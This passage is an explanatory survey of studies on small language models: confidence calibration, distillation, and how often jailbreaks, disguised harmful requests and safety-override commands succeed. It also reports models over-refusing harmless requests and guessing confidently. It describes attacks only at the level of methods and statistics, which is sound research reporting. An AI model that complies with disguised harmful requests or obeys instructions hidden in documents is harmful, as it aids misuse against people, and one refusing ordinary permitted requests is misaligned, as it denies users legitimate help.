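Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model picked an answer and stated its confidence as a whole number out of 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as tempting wrong answers. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models:

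| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

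ECE falls steeply with size because larger models are more accurate, not because they are more cautious. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and test, so the gap between confidence and accuracy closed as accuracy rose towards that level. The 7-billion-parameter model looks well calibrated on school science but much less so on TruthfulQA, where it makes more mistakes.

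Discrimination improved much less. Models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, so their stated confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. Even Gemma 3 12B, which got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, had an AUROC of only 0.509 on them.

A developer can correct a model's confidence scores by checking a sample of its answers and adjusting the scores to match how often those answers were right. With 200 samples, Shen cut the ECE of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030. But a correction that keeps answers in the same order of confidence can't make the model better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and this model's AUROC was 0.516, close to chance. After the correction, the model mostly gave its answers about a one-in-four chance of being right, whether or not they were.

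Shen then looked for a confidence level above which a model could answer alone, with 95% assurance that fewer than 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified: Qwen2.5-14B on both tests and Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 43.6% of questions alone. No combination qualified at a 10% limit, though larger samples might have allowed some to. Shen also applied confidence levels chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, and all five models tested that way went over the 20% limit, so a company couldn't safely set one confidence level for a small model and use it for every kind of question.

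These were multiple-choice tests of compressed models, none above 14 billion parameters. Other studies suggest that the link between size and calibration is weaker in other settings. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to classify pairs of sentences. Accuracy rose with size, but calibration showed no consistent trend.

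Frontier models also vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 private questions, some of them unanswerable. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a model would get by guessing at random and reporting its true chance of being right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88% and changed too little with question difficulty. On the easiest questions of one test, the models were underconfident, with 80.5% stated confidence and 92.0% accuracy.

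### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to the way developers train and grade models. Kalai and colleagues expect base models to be roughly calibrated. If a base model consistently gave too much probability to the texts it rated most likely, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so ordinary training should remove the error. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues also found poorer calibration in models trained on human feedback, although a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of this.

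A calibrated base model will still make things up. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but later training often discourages that.

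Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. Of ten popular tests that researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

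Little of this argument depends on size. The scoring rewards guessing at any size, and facts that appear once are a problem for every model. But the theory also includes errors from models that can't represent a pattern well enough to separate true statements from false ones, and small models are more prone to these because their capacity is limited. Guessing also does more harm in a model that knows less. If typical models with 8 billion and 800 billion parameters both answered every question on Li's test of obscure facts, the smaller one would be wrong about twice as often.

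OpenAI's accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that it may sometimes be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer. This is plausible for subjects the model has no knowledge of, but small models usually have patchy knowledge. They have learned the famous facts about a subject and few of the obscure ones, so they often face the harder judgement as well.

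### Could distillation make a model overconfident?

A teacher model's answers reflect what the teacher knows. Suppose it can answer 60 of 100 obscure questions and correctly declines the other 40. A student model knows only 20 of those 60 answers but perfectly copies which questions the teacher answers and which it declines. The student will answer the same 60 questions, giving correct answers to 20 and made-up answers to the remaining 40 of those. Learning when the teacher says "I don't know" is of little use to the student because its own knowledge has different gaps. Every confident answer about something the student never learned also trains it to give a specific name or date when a question calls for one, even when it doesn't know the answer.

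This would explain the warning from Thinking Machines that student models can pick up confidence without accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. The study supports only part of this explanation because it concerned new facts in general, whatever their source.

Few studies test distillation directly, and they measure different things. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, using multiple-choice algebra word problems. The researchers trained one student on the teacher's token probabilities and another on the output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activity.

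| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 points |
| Student trained on the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

The student trained on the overconfident teacher was also overconfident, but less so than its teacher, so distillation passed on the problem without making it worse. The student trained on the well-calibrated probe was much less overconfident than the first student. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) explains that a teacher can pass on its overconfidence because it puts too much probability on its wrong answers, and a student that matches those probabilities learns the same errors. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) argues more generally that ordinary distillation transfers accuracy but doesn't necessarily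 transfer calibration.

A larger teacher can improve a student's calibration. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students only on the teacher's most likely next token, and those with small teachers were overconfident. Larger teachers reduced the overconfidence at the high end and lowered the overall calibration error. However, the study measured calibration against the teacher's probabilities, so a student could score well and still be confidently wrong about the world.

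*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes extra help, such as an expert's solution. The teacher's high confidence can be justified because it has the solution. The student is trained to match the teacher's words, including lines such as "Confidence: 1.0", without that help. Something similar could happen in ordinary distillation, because larger teachers also have information that their students lack, but this experiment didn't test that.

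For Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| Distillation using expert solutions | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
| Distillation using the model's own successful attempts | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points |

Distillation raised stated confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them narrowed, although Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation makes overconfidence worse. It had mixed effects on whether models gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On a test of using software tools, the chance that one of Qwen3-8B's right answers had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after training on expert solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose from 0.351 to 0.503. The gap between confidence and accuracy also failed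 to narrow on an unfamiliar subject. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B answered 36.7% of the chemistry questions correctly while its stated confidence was 96.1%, which made it about as overconfident as before the training.

After distillation with expert solutions, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters were all overconfident, reporting close to 100% confidence on average. Changing the training data helped more than increasing model size. The researchers let the student try each question eight times and replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. This made Qwen3-8B somewhat underconfident in chemistry, with 50.0% accuracy and 38.2% stated confidence, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.486 to 0.266.

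None of these experiments directly tests the most worrying case, a small chatbot trained on a larger model's answers to factual questions that the small one can't answer. To show that distillation causes any overconfidence, researchers would also have to compare that chatbot with one of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation is a plausible cause of overconfidence in small models, and there is good evidence that students can inherit it, but how much of it comes from distillation is unknown.

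### Training a small model to state its uncertainty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 not to guess. They first used the penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and put a different confidence threshold in each prompt. But the model largely ignored the threshold and declined to answer too often, even when the instructions allowed any guess.

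They then had the model give an answer and a confidence p between 0 and 1, and used this reward:

reward = 2p × c − p²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if it reports 30% and −0.27 if it reports 90%. The reward also rises with accuracy, so training still encourages the model to solve the problem.

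The researchers trained the model only on mathematics. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
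| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B after training | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| BeyondAIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| SimpleQA | Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

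On mathematics, the trained model's calibration error was close to GPT-5's, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewarded only right answers, raised accuracy to 36.1% but left the calibration error at 0.560. The new reward therefore improved calibration without reducing accuracy. However, the frontier models were only prompted to give their confidence, and they might also have improved with the same training.

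The results on factual questions are weaker than Wu and colleagues claim. They describe the small model's calibration on SimpleQA as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. It matched Gemini, but Gemini's error was almost as high as the 0.455 Gemini would have got by claiming certainty every time. Grok-4 was clearly better and GPT-5 far better. The small model would also have had a much better Brier score, about 0.055 instead of 0.341, if it had stated 5.8% confidence every time, which requires no insight into individual questions.

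Still, some of what the model learned from mathematics carried over. The published figures imply that, if it declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would have answered at least 80% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly before training and between 40% and 46% afterwards. Despite this large improvement, it would still give about eight or more wrong answers for every right one. A stricter cut-off would remove more of the errors, but also more of the few right answers.

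## Do small models refuse harmful requests less reliably?

Some small models comply with most harmful requests, while others of the same size refuse nearly all of them. Among models with similar training, larger ones tend to refuse plainly worded harmful requests more reliably, but this advantage often shrinks or disappears when the request is disguised. Safety training explains more of the variation among small models than size does.

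### What the tests measure

A plain harmful request asks outright for something like bomb-making instructions. A disguised one, often called a jailbreak, rewords the request to get past the model's refusal training. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce harmful output. Researchers usually have too many replies to read, so they use a program or another language model to classify which ones are harmful.

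The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a judge that looked for standard refusal phrases, which gave Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 40.8%. That judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. When a language model judged the content of the same replies, the rate was 18.4%.

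A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two tests for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous. An example would be asking how to kill a frozen computer program. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace wrongful refusals to the examples used in safety training. The harmful requests in those examples also contain harmless words and phrasings, and a model can learn to refuse whenever these appear.

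### Surveys of small models

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, February 2025) tested 13 models with up to about 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. Most of the smaller models handled plain harmful requests well. Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to 2.0% of them and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 to 1.4%, compared with 5.9% for Llama 3 8B. But TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 63.8%.

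Disguised requests succeeded more often against most of the models. The researchers conclude that security gets worse as models get smaller, but their results within model families don't support this. For the Qwen2.5 models, the success rate rose with size, from 34.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.9% at 1.5 billion and 50.4% at 3 billion. Disguised requests also succeeded less often against Llama 3.2 1B (7.4%) than against the 3-billion-parameter version (23.5%).

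Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, which first appeared in March 2025 and was revised for a conference in November 2026. They tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and put 70 harmful questions to each, both plainly and disguised in 11 ways. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 36 of the models, and 22 of the 59 complied with more than half of the plain requests.

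Model size had almost no relationship with the average attack success rate. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, was +0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The amount of training text was more strongly related to attack success, at least for plain requests, where the correlation was −0.49, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often on models trained on more text. For two of the more elaborate disguises, the correlation was about +0.15, so more text didn't seem to help. These correlations don't show that training on more text makes a model safer, since developers who can afford more text may also do more safety training.

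Wang and colleagues also found that a common late stage of training can weaken refusals. In preference tuning, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better-rated one. Three models in the survey had versions from before and after this stage:

| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Average of all methods, before | Average of all methods, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
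| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

After preference tuning, the models often started to refuse and then complied anyway. The researchers attribute this to the ratings, which rewarded helpfulness and included too few examples of good refusals.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured a similar change in OLMo 2 1B, a public model from the research institute Ai2. According to their judge, the model failed to refuse 14.7% of plain harmful requests before preference tuning and 22.8% after it. It also answered more of the harmless requests, up from 55.7% before tuning to 69.3% after. So part of the apparent loss of safety may be a general drop in how readily the model refuses.

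### Small and large models from one developer

Models from the same developer usually have more similar training, although it is rarely identical. Wang and colleagues included two larger models for comparison, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B. These are the success rates for four families:

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Average of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |
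| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 22.9% | 38.8% |

Larger StableLM models were safer, as expected. Larger Qwen3 models were safer only on plain requests, and most of that improvement came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The 4-billion and 14-billion versions differed by two questions out of 70. In the Llama and Gemma families, the smaller model did better on both measures.

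Wang and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable than large ones to plain requests. Their averages support this, but they tested only two large models, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Several small models did better than both, including the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, which complied with only 10% of plain requests.

### Two newer comparisons

Chang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size. They took public base models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data collection, and gave them the same safety training. They then sent each model 3,212 disguised harmful requests, 20 times each. On average, the models failed to refuse 78.4% of the time at 150 million parameters, 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion.

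This is the clearest evidence that size helps, but the 1-billion-parameter models also went through more pretraining steps. The judge also counted many refusals as compliance. It put the average failure rate across all the 1-billion-parameter models in the study at 52.8%, which the researchers lowered to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. They didn't check the smaller models this way, so the true gap between sizes could be larger or smaller than it appears. The study measured whether models refused, but a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless to someone who wants to do harm.

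The same study shows how much chance affects such comparisons. The researchers used three base models for each of 25 data collections, and the three differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. When they compared two collections using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Of 91 disguises, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on another model trained on the same data in only 27% of cases. A difference of a few percentage points between one small model and one large model may therefore have nothing to do with size.

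Niloy and Rahaman tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 requests for each. The correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, which suggests that attacks succeed less often on larger models. But it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12); with only seven models, that would have required a correlation of about −0.79. Mistral 7B had by far the highest attack success rate, at 62.0%, compared with 30.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, 20.0% for Phi-4 14B and 17.2% for Llama 3 8B.

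The judge rated most of these successes as only partly harmful. It rated just 2.6% of all replies as giving usable harmful content. The researchers haven't validated the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models being scored.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Someone can also hide instructions in an email or web page that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Wang and colleagues left tools and document search out of their tests, so their results don't show whether small models are easier to mislead this way.

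Niloy and Rahaman included a similar test, using commands that claimed to cancel the model's safety rules. These succeeded 8% of the time overall, with rates of 0% for Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, 6% for Llama 3.2 3B and 36% for Mistral 7B. But the commands were part of the user's own message. A model that rejects them could still follow an ordinary-looking instruction in a web page, such as one to forward a file. Neither study settles whether resistance to hidden instructions improves with model size.

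### Why the results disagree

The studies cover different ranges of model size. Chang and colleagues compared models of up to 1 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models of up to 5 billion, and Niloy and Rahaman started at 3 billion. Size could matter a lot when a model is barely able to learn what a harmful request looks like, and much less in larger models.

The models' training also varies much more in some studies than in others. Chang and colleagues kept the pretraining data and safety training the same across model sizes. Wang and colleagues compared models from many developers, so differences in training could hide any benefit of size.

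Some models are also too weak to understand a disguised request. In Yi and colleagues' study, harmful requests to TinyLlama succeeded 63.8% of the time when they were plain, but 35.2% when they were disguised. The researchers read its replies and found that it often produced meaningless phrases, which the judge counted as harmless. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 0.5-billion-parameter MobiLlama complied with 52.9% of plain requests but only 1.4% of those in one elaborate disguise.

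A more capable model can be safer in one test and less safe in another. Wang and colleagues compared attack success with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher scores tended to be better at resisting plain requests (a correlation of −0.71 between score and attack success) but worse at resisting requests disguised in two elaborate ways (+0.54 and +0.55). Averaging over many kinds of request can hide both effects.

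The weakest models also give less useful help when they do comply. In several of the more vulnerable families, more than 40% of the text in successful replies was repetition, compared with under 5% for the two larger models. When asked for ways to hurt people, one TinyLlama model repeated generic phrases about sharp objects. A success rate counts such a reply the same as a detailed plan, so it overstates the danger from very weak models.

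Finally, the choice of questions and judge can matter more than the factors above. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 2.0% of plain requests in Yi and colleagues' study and 21.4% in Wang and colleagues'. Results can be much closer when researchers use the same questions and judge. Yi and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B complied with 4.5% of the 313 questions in StrongREJECT. Shi, Wang and colleagues found 4.8% in *EASE*, using the same questions and judge.

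### The Anti-Defamation League's test

In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, tested how 17 open-weight models respond to requests for antisemitic or dangerous material. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. The models gave harmful content in 68% of replies to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of replies to one asking for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, and 14% of replies to one asking for Holocaust denial material. Many of the addresses they gave were wrong.

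ADL combined refusals, harmful content and attempts to get around safety rules into a score out of 100. Among the open-weight models in the main results, Phi-4 scored highest, with 84, and Gemma 3 lowest, with 57. Of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4o scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 75. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 99, but ADL left it out of most of the results because it had refused almost everything.

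The results don't follow size closely. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused least often, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced the most harmful content. On one prompt, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 wrote off-topic nonsense, while the 14-billion-parameter version gave a more coherent answer that repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, refused or redirected the user in some of its replies, so developers can evidently improve a model's responses without making it larger.

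The score is rough. ADL's software looked for words such as "weapon" and "racist", which can also appear in a reply that criticises the request. People reviewed some of the results. GPT-5 may have lost points because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse. ADL describes the study as exploratory and its sample as unrepresentative.

### Size or safety training?

In Yi and colleagues' study, models of about 1 billion parameters gave harmful answers to plain requests at rates ranging from 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.8% for TinyLlama. Size can't explain that difference. Safety training may, but the two models also differ in other ways. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of safety training more directly.

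The researchers gave the same 1-billion-parameter base models a different set of safety examples, with the same number of examples and the same number of refusals of harmful requests. The average failure rate on disguised requests, as scored by the judge, fell from about 49% to 25%. This drop of about 24 percentage points was almost as large as the 29-point drop from making the model nearly seven times larger, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. On two other data collections, the new examples reduced the rate by 14 to 16 points.

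Wang and colleagues report that attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average success rate of 28.9%. The rates were 6.7% and 1.6% for two models of the same size whose training included examples of reasoning about safety. A simple safety reminder in the prompt also worked better on models that already had good safety training. It cut the success rate to between 54% and 86% of its original level in the more robust model families, but did little for the weaker ones.

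Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 before and after two kinds of safety tuning. Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with a method called STAR-1 and to 41.2% with the other. STAR-1 was also the method behind the 6.7% success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, so that low figure may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

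The evidence therefore suggests that differences among small models come more from safety training than from size, which has a real but less consistent effect. Anyone choosing a model would learn more from its results on both harmful and harmless requests than from its parameter count.

### Reserving safety reasoning for risky requests

A model can catch more disguised harmful requests if it reasons about whether a request is safe before answering. But reasoning about every request makes replies longer and slower, which is a particular problem on a phone. Shi and colleagues designed EASE to make small models reason only when a request looks like a disguised harmful one.

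EASE has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives harmful requests and the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and a safe reply. The small model trains on the requests, reasoning and replies, but not the rules. After this stage, it tends to reason about everything. In the second stage, the researchers find disguised requests that the original small model failed to refuse. They train the new model to reason about 1,500 of these, but to respond directly to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks.

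The best teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which worked better than a 32-billion-parameter one or R1 itself. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. This resembles the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in ordinary distillation. However, Shi and colleagues compared teachers using only one student and 250 test requests.

They tested EASE on three small models, using 2,000 disguised requests from a collection called WildJailbreak. The table gives the attack success rates, along with the average length of replies to harmless common-sense questions:

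| Added safety training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% | 31 tokens |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 29 tokens |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 330 tokens |
| EASE | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 33 tokens |

EASE gave the lowest attack success rates and kept replies to harmless questions short. The models reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised requests and none of the ordinary tasks. Their scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics changed little.

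The WildJailbreak results probably overstate how well EASE works, because the researchers took the disguised requests for its second stage from WildJailbreak's training set. On harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, EASE was only slightly better than constant reasoning for the two Qwen models (11.9% against 12.2%, and 12.2% against 13.0%), but much better for Llama (8.4% against 21.9%). The researchers also used the same judge to filter the first stage's training examples and to score the final models, so any systematic errors by the judge could affect both.

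Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often models trained with EASE refuse harmless requests. Ordinary knowledge and mathematics questions rarely sound dangerous, so good scores on them don't show whether such a model would answer a harmless question about poisons or weapons.

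## What does distillation do to a model's safety training?

Distillation often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless or the teacher is safer than the student. The loss varies greatly from model to model. Much of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general, since training on the same texts without a teacher can do similar damage. Developers can repair much of the damage, and a student can become safer than it was before distillation if its training data contain enough clear refusals.

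### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1's training, which consisted largely of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic. For safety, DeepSeek collected replies to 106,000 prompts, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and trained a scoring model on the labels. It used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

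DeepSeek made R1's distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples. R1's safety training could therefore affect the distilled models only through any refusals and warnings in those examples.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six students with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. The researchers work at the telecoms company China Unicom. Their Chinese-language test has multiple-choice questions on recognising risky content, and open questions that a model should refuse. For the open questions they recorded refusals, responsible replies (which steer the user towards something constructive) and harmful replies. Each cell gives the chat model's score, then the student's:

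| Student | Recognised risky content | Refused | Responsible reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0% → 1.3% |
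| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

The China Unicom team concludes that distillation harms safety. The scores for recognising risk and replying responsibly fit that conclusion, as each fell in four of the six models. But the rate of harmful replies also fell in four, and the average dropped from 5.6% to 3.1%. The most consistent loss was in recognising discrimination, where every distilled model did worse than its counterpart and the 7-billion-parameter one fell from 61.5% to 36.1%. The damage did not increase as models got smaller. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model's recognition score fell most, while the smallest model's rose slightly, perhaps because it was already so low.

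The table can't show that distillation removed existing refusals from the five smaller students. The team treats the chat models as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek's release page lists plain base models for those five and a chat model only for the 70-billion-parameter student. For the smaller five, the table therefore compares two ways of further training a base model, DeepSeek's and the original developer's.

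The largest student does allow a true before-and-after comparison, although it is far from small. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested it against Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model it came from. The figures are the shares of responses that gave no help with a harmful task:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% |
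| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe on all four tests, though the original was hardly safe either. Results also varied by subject. On the first test, the student did more than 20 points worse on security risks but 11 points better on hateful content. When both models gave unsafe answers to the same question, automatic graders rated the student's as more useful to the person asking. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for reasoning eroded Llama's existing safety training. But in the Chinese test, the student did better than the original on refusals and harmful replies, so even this clean comparison gives mixed results.

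### Repairing the students

The China Unicom team also tried to fix the models. It fine-tuned every parameter on about 50,000 examples, which mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning so that the students wouldn't forget how to reason. These are averages over the six sizes:

| | Chat models | R1 students | Repaired students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
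| Refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible reply | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful reply | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The repaired students beat the ordinary chat models on every measure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the smallest gain on recognition, at 5.3 points. The harm to reasoning was modest. Across the students and R1, which got the same treatment, coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Changes ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1 on a mathematics test, and from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 5.0 on hard science questions.

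The results may somewhat overstate the safety gains, because the new examples covered discrimination and infringement of rights, which are also categories in the test. The evaluation also left out harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it didn't test whether the students wrongly refuse them. Another safety method, STAR-1, sharply raised wrongful refusals in one of these students, as the previous section described.

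### Distilling on harmless tasks

To test whether distillation removes refusals, researchers have to start with a student that already has them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this with three pairs of chat models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Llama 3.1 8B taught Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B taught Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B taught Qwen2.5 3B. They trained the students on a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, with half of the training signal coming from the written answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities.

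The researchers also varied the prompt template, the formatting around each message. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Some student models trained with these markers and others on plain text, but the main tests all used the chat template, as a real product would. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning on the same examples in chat format without a teacher.

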